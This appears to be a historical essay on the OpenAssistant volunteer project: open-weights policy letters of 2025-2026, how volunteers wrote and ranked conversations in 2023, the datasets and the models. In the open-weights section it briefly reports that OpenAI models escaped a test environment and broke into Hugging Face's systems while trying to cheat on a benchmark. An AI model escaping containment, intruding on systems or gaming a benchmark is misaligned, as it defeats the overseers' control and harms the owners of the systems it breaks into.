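LAION argued for openness again in November 2025, when it signed Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), an open letter to the leaders of France, Germany and the European Commission. The emphasis had moved from individuals to Europe, which the signatories wanted to depend less on outside suppliers. They asked for easier access to publicly funded computers, as Schuhmann had in 2023. On safety, they argued that open source is more transparent and allows independent audits, but did not discuss misuse.

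In July 2026, GPU MODE, a programming community that Köpf co-founded, signed a similar American letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). LAION was not among the more than 270 signatories, but OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were, the three companies Schuhmann had named first in his thought experiment. The letter conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argued, much as Schuhmann had, that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need equally capable models.

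Anthropic did not sign, and that month it challenged this assumption. It worried that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while a defence would take years. It said it was not calling for a ban on open-weight models as a category, and asked for safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes that evidence of safety should decide how openly a developer may release a model. In July, closed OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Keeping the weights private had not prevented the break-in, but it meant OpenAI could still change or withdraw the models afterwards.

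GPU MODE's signature does not show what Köpf himself thinks, and he did not address the question in his recent interview with SPRIND about funding for new European AI laboratories. He expects AI systems to begin speeding up their own development. One breakthrough he hopes for is AI that can design its own improved successor while people monitor and control the process. He said the main responsibility of people who build such models is to keep them acting as their operators and society want, with human oversight. This goes much further toward the second kind of alignment than Kilcher wanted to go in 2023. Köpf also wants models to be "broadly accessible", but he did not say whether that means publishing their weights or only offering access, for example through a company's website.

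## January to April 2023: recruiting the public, and what the volunteers produced

On 4 January 2023, OpenAssistant was still a project for people who could write code. Its organisers planned to let the public contribute conversations from 15 January, which gave the developers eleven days to finish the website.

### Opening the site

OpenAssistant's design allowed volunteers to work on the website or through the Discord bot, which would send them the same tasks in private messages and post news in public channels. The design also called for leaderboards, an administration page and a website that worked well on phones.

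LAION's undated notes on the early versions list the kind of work needed to open a site to the public. The developers put real scores on the leaderboards, shut out banned users, and wrote terms of service and a privacy policy. One of them added a warning for volunteers who submitted a ranking without changing the order, since someone in a hurry could accept the order already on the screen.

The site opened almost on time. The oldest message in OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, the final version of the data, dates from the evening of 16 January. The site could have opened a little later if that message was a developer's test, or a little earlier if the organisers deleted older messages. The founders published their written appeal for help almost three weeks after the site opened.

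### What volunteers did on the site

A volunteer could pick a kind of task or take a random one, which the program chose according to what the conversations needed most. Writing opening prompts was so popular that the organisers held a lottery to decide which prompts would be developed into conversations. Answering as the assistant earned more points because it was much harder, as a good answer often required research. Kilcher and colleagues say that many users still enjoyed it most.

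Contributors earned some of their points later, if others ranked their answers highly, and lost points if others marked their answers as spam. Moderators had a private "Trollboard" listing the users who had drawn the most complaints, so a few moderators could monitor thousands of contributors.

Under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues published, a conversation tree was complete at nine messages, and three people reviewed each message. Each tree therefore needed 27 reviews, as well as the rankings. This explains why volunteers finished more than 625,000 tasks but wrote only about 153,000 messages. When Kilcher announced the April release in *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*, he cited "over 600k human-generated data points", which presumably included the reviews and rankings.

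Three people had to rank each set of competing replies, and the program merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs, which counts how many people preferred each reply to each of the others. Suppose two volunteers rank three frog stories A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer A and B to C, and two of the three prefer A to B, so the merged order is A, B, C. Sometimes the majorities form a circle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. The method then accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would complete the circle.

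The organisers told volunteers in their guidelines to keep answers concise and not to rank replies by length. However, the page for writing answers had a progress bar that encouraged longer ones.

### The appeal and the first reactions

In their appeal of 5 February, Kilcher and colleagues asked the public to help collect data for "the largest and most open alternative to ChatGPT". They had no assistant to offer yet. The first prompt in one copy of the data on Hugging Face dates from that afternoon and was a request for a short introduction to "monopsony", a market with a single buyer.

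The February appeal, meant for anyone who could write a question or an answer, is the earliest announcement on the project blog, though Kilcher may have mentioned OpenAssistant on his channel before then. The later posts, which LAION lists in order, followed the work. "Open Assistant Inference Backend Development (Hands-On Coding)", a video for potential developers, showed the programming of the system that would deliver the assistant's replies. "Open Assistant First Models are here!" came next, then a livestream about AI alignment, and on 15 April the release video, which shared its title with Kilcher's announcement.

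Commenters on online forums were more confident in the data than in the planned assistant. One thought the conversations would be valuable even if the organisers never finished a model. The same commenter said the hardest item on the roadmap, and one still unproven, was fitting a good model into the 24 gigabytes of memory on a top consumer graphics card. Another doubted that home computers could run language models, because BLOOM, a large open model, needed 352 gigabytes.

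Volunteers also recruited contributors. On Reddit, a user called coconautico presented the site as a question-and-answer game that would stop any one company or country from controlling virtual assistants. The thread dates from 24 February or later, because it mentions LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced that day. Coconautico wrote that the project already had more data than OpenAI had when it launched ChatGPT. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known that, because the company had published figures only for InstructGPT. Another commenter put OpenAssistant's total at about 50,000 responses.

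A reader of the thread asked what would stop volunteers from pasting in answers from Wikipedia or ChatGPT. Coconautico admitted that many were doing this but thought it didn't matter, because hundreds of people were ranking the answers and the best would rise to the top. Rankings help remove bad answers, but a passage copied from Wikipedia may be the best answer, and voters would then rank it highly.

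The organisers were stricter and forbade unedited copying in their guidelines, including from ChatGPT. They banned people they caught doing it and deleted their contributions. They also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues conceded that they had probably missed some machine-written text.

### How much publicity helped

Kilcher and colleagues charted the Discord group's growth, changes to the code, the stars users gave the project on GitHub, and views of YouTube videos about it. They concluded from the timing that "certain media events have influenced the development". This is plausible, but video makers also pick subjects that are already becoming popular, and the constant news coverage of ChatGPT that winter could have raised all four measures at once. The charts leave out the number of messages people wrote, which mattered most to the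 project.

Carlos Santana, who makes Spanish-language YouTube videos about AI, promoted the OpenAssistant site to his audience. Kilcher and colleagues thank him in their paper, in a Spanish sentence that OpenAssistant translated from English. By 12 April, when the organisers closed the first dataset, OpenAssistant had 43,061 messages in Spanish, 27 per cent of the total. It had 5,279 in German, although LAION is a German organisation, and 2,969 in Brazilian Portuguese. Catalan had more messages than Italian or Japanese, and Basque had almost as many as Japanese, so many of the volunteers probably came from Spain.

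Spanish also grew much more slowly after April, as a comparison of the two datasets shows.

| Language | Messages by 12 April 2023 | Added by 5 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71,956 | 13,159 |
| Spanish | 43,061 | 4,452 |
| Russian | 9,089 | 6,901 |
| German | 5,279 | 3,119 |
| Chinese | 4,962 | 6,243 |
| All languages | 161,443 | 47,141 |

Spanish made up only 9 per cent of the later messages. Publicity of some sort most likely caused the burst of Spanish messages. The pattern would fit a popular presenter sending his audience to the site for a while, but other people may have promoted it in Spanish too, and Kilcher and colleagues credit "prominent figures" in the plural.

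The publicity around the release seems to have had much less effect on data collection. Six days after the release, another volunteer, Maguire, wrote in *OpenAssistant Storms YouTube!* that YouTube had been "on fire (almost as much as our servers)" with videos about the project. But volunteers completed only about 17 conversation trees a day from 12 April until November, down from about 120 a day between mid-January and 12 April. Many newcomers probably wanted to talk to the assistant, which they could now do, rather than write its replies. Some of them still helped by rating its replies in the chat, which these figures don't include.

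### Who came, and what they made

The first dataset, OASST1, contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers. Of its 66,497 conversation trees, only 10,968 were complete, while 52,159 consisted of a single prompt still waiting in the lottery. Far more volunteers wanted to write prompts than to answer and check them.

Volunteers passed Kilcher's target of 50,000 demonstrations. The dataset has 69,614 assistant messages. Programs wrote 8,576 of all the messages in the dataset, so people wrote at least 61,000 of the assistant messages. The messages were in many languages and varied in quality. For one later model, the developers kept only the better-ranked replies in 20 languages, which left 29,899 training examples, more than twice the 13,000 prompts in OpenAI's demonstration set.

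A small number of very active users wrote a large share of the data. The organisers announced a contributor survey on Discord, and 270 people answered it. For 111 of them, or 41 per cent, this was their first community project. Over 95 per cent were glad to have taken part, but only 62 per cent found the work enjoyable, and 41 per cent found it repetitive.

The survey probably makes the volunteers look more satisfied than they were. Someone who tried two tasks, got bored and left was unlikely to be reading the project's Discord announcements, as Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge. The same problem affects their best-known finding about the contributors, that 89.1 per cent identified as male and the median age was 26. These figures appear to come from the survey, which about 2 per cent of the volunteers answered, but Kilcher and colleagues apply them to all the annotators, and The Decoder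 repeated that the data came mostly from men. The share of men was probably high, given where the project recruited, but the exact figure is uncertain.

### What became of the plan

The first release, on 15 April, missed the January target and lacked reinforcement learning. Stanley wrote that day that the team had trained two sizes of model. The smaller had 12 billion parameters and was based on Pythia, an open model from EleutherAI, so anyone could use it commercially. The larger was based on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, which Meta allowed only for research. Neither base model was among the four on the founders' original list.

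The hardware goal was barely achievable. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model fills all 24 gigabytes of the best consumer card and leaves no room for the conversation. The larger one needs about 60 gigabytes. Storing each of its parameters in four bits would cut that to 15 but somewhat reduce its quality. The public chat site ran a LLaMA model on computers from Stability AI and Hugging Face. Another sponsor, Weights & Biases, gave the team its software for managing training runs. Kilcher said on the Super Data Science Podcast that Hugging Face's support mattered most once the public wanted to try the models.

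The organisers tried to return to the original plan for rankings. From 10 March, very early Pythia models generated some of the replies on the site, and volunteers could rank them, according to an encyclopedia-style entry on iiab.live. But the reward models were trained on rankings of human-written replies.

They later added reinforcement learning, with mixed results. In one test, another language model compares the assistants' answers, and each assistant is rated on its wins, as in chess. The LLaMA model scored 979 with only supervised fine-tuning and 1,068 with reinforcement learning, which means the second version should win about 63 per cent of the time. On a general set of tests from OpenAI, the two were practically level. On a programming test, the share of problems solved fell from 20 to 15 per cent, while ChatGPT solved 72 per cent. The gains from reinforcement learning were less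 consistent than InstructGPT's. Kilcher and colleagues planned to collect rankings of their own model's output to find out whether the human-written replies in the reward model's training were the cause.

The rest of the roadmap hardly got started. The founders had wanted search and outside tools by the end of March. In April, The Decoder reported early experiments with a Google search plugin, and Stanley listed such integrations as future work.

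### The end of the project

By the end of April, OpenAssistant had more competition, some of it from two of its sponsors, Hugging Face and Stability AI. Slashdot's *Another Open Source Alternative to ChatGPT Released by Hugging Face* (2023) described a "growing family" of open assistants and models, including one that Stability AI had released the week before.

Kilcher announced the end of the project on 24 October 2023 in a video called "OpenAssistant is Completed". According to Willison, the organisers could no longer justify the effort of running the servers and moderation teams, and they considered the main job done because other developers were already using the data. Both reasons fit the slower pace of contributions, since a public site needs moderators even when its visitors write little. In the podcast interview published that November, Kilcher said that interest had waned and that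 the data was the project's main success. The models were fun, he said, "but other people can train models too".

The final dataset has 208,584 messages and 13,854 complete conversation trees. Other developers have used the data without OpenAssistant's models or its reward model. The makers of Guanaco, an open chat model, took only the highest-rated path through each conversation, which gave them 9,846 examples, according to AlphaNeural. The volunteers' rankings helped them choose good demonstrations. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst*, part of its software for training language models, includes a program that downloads OASST1 and prepares it for use.
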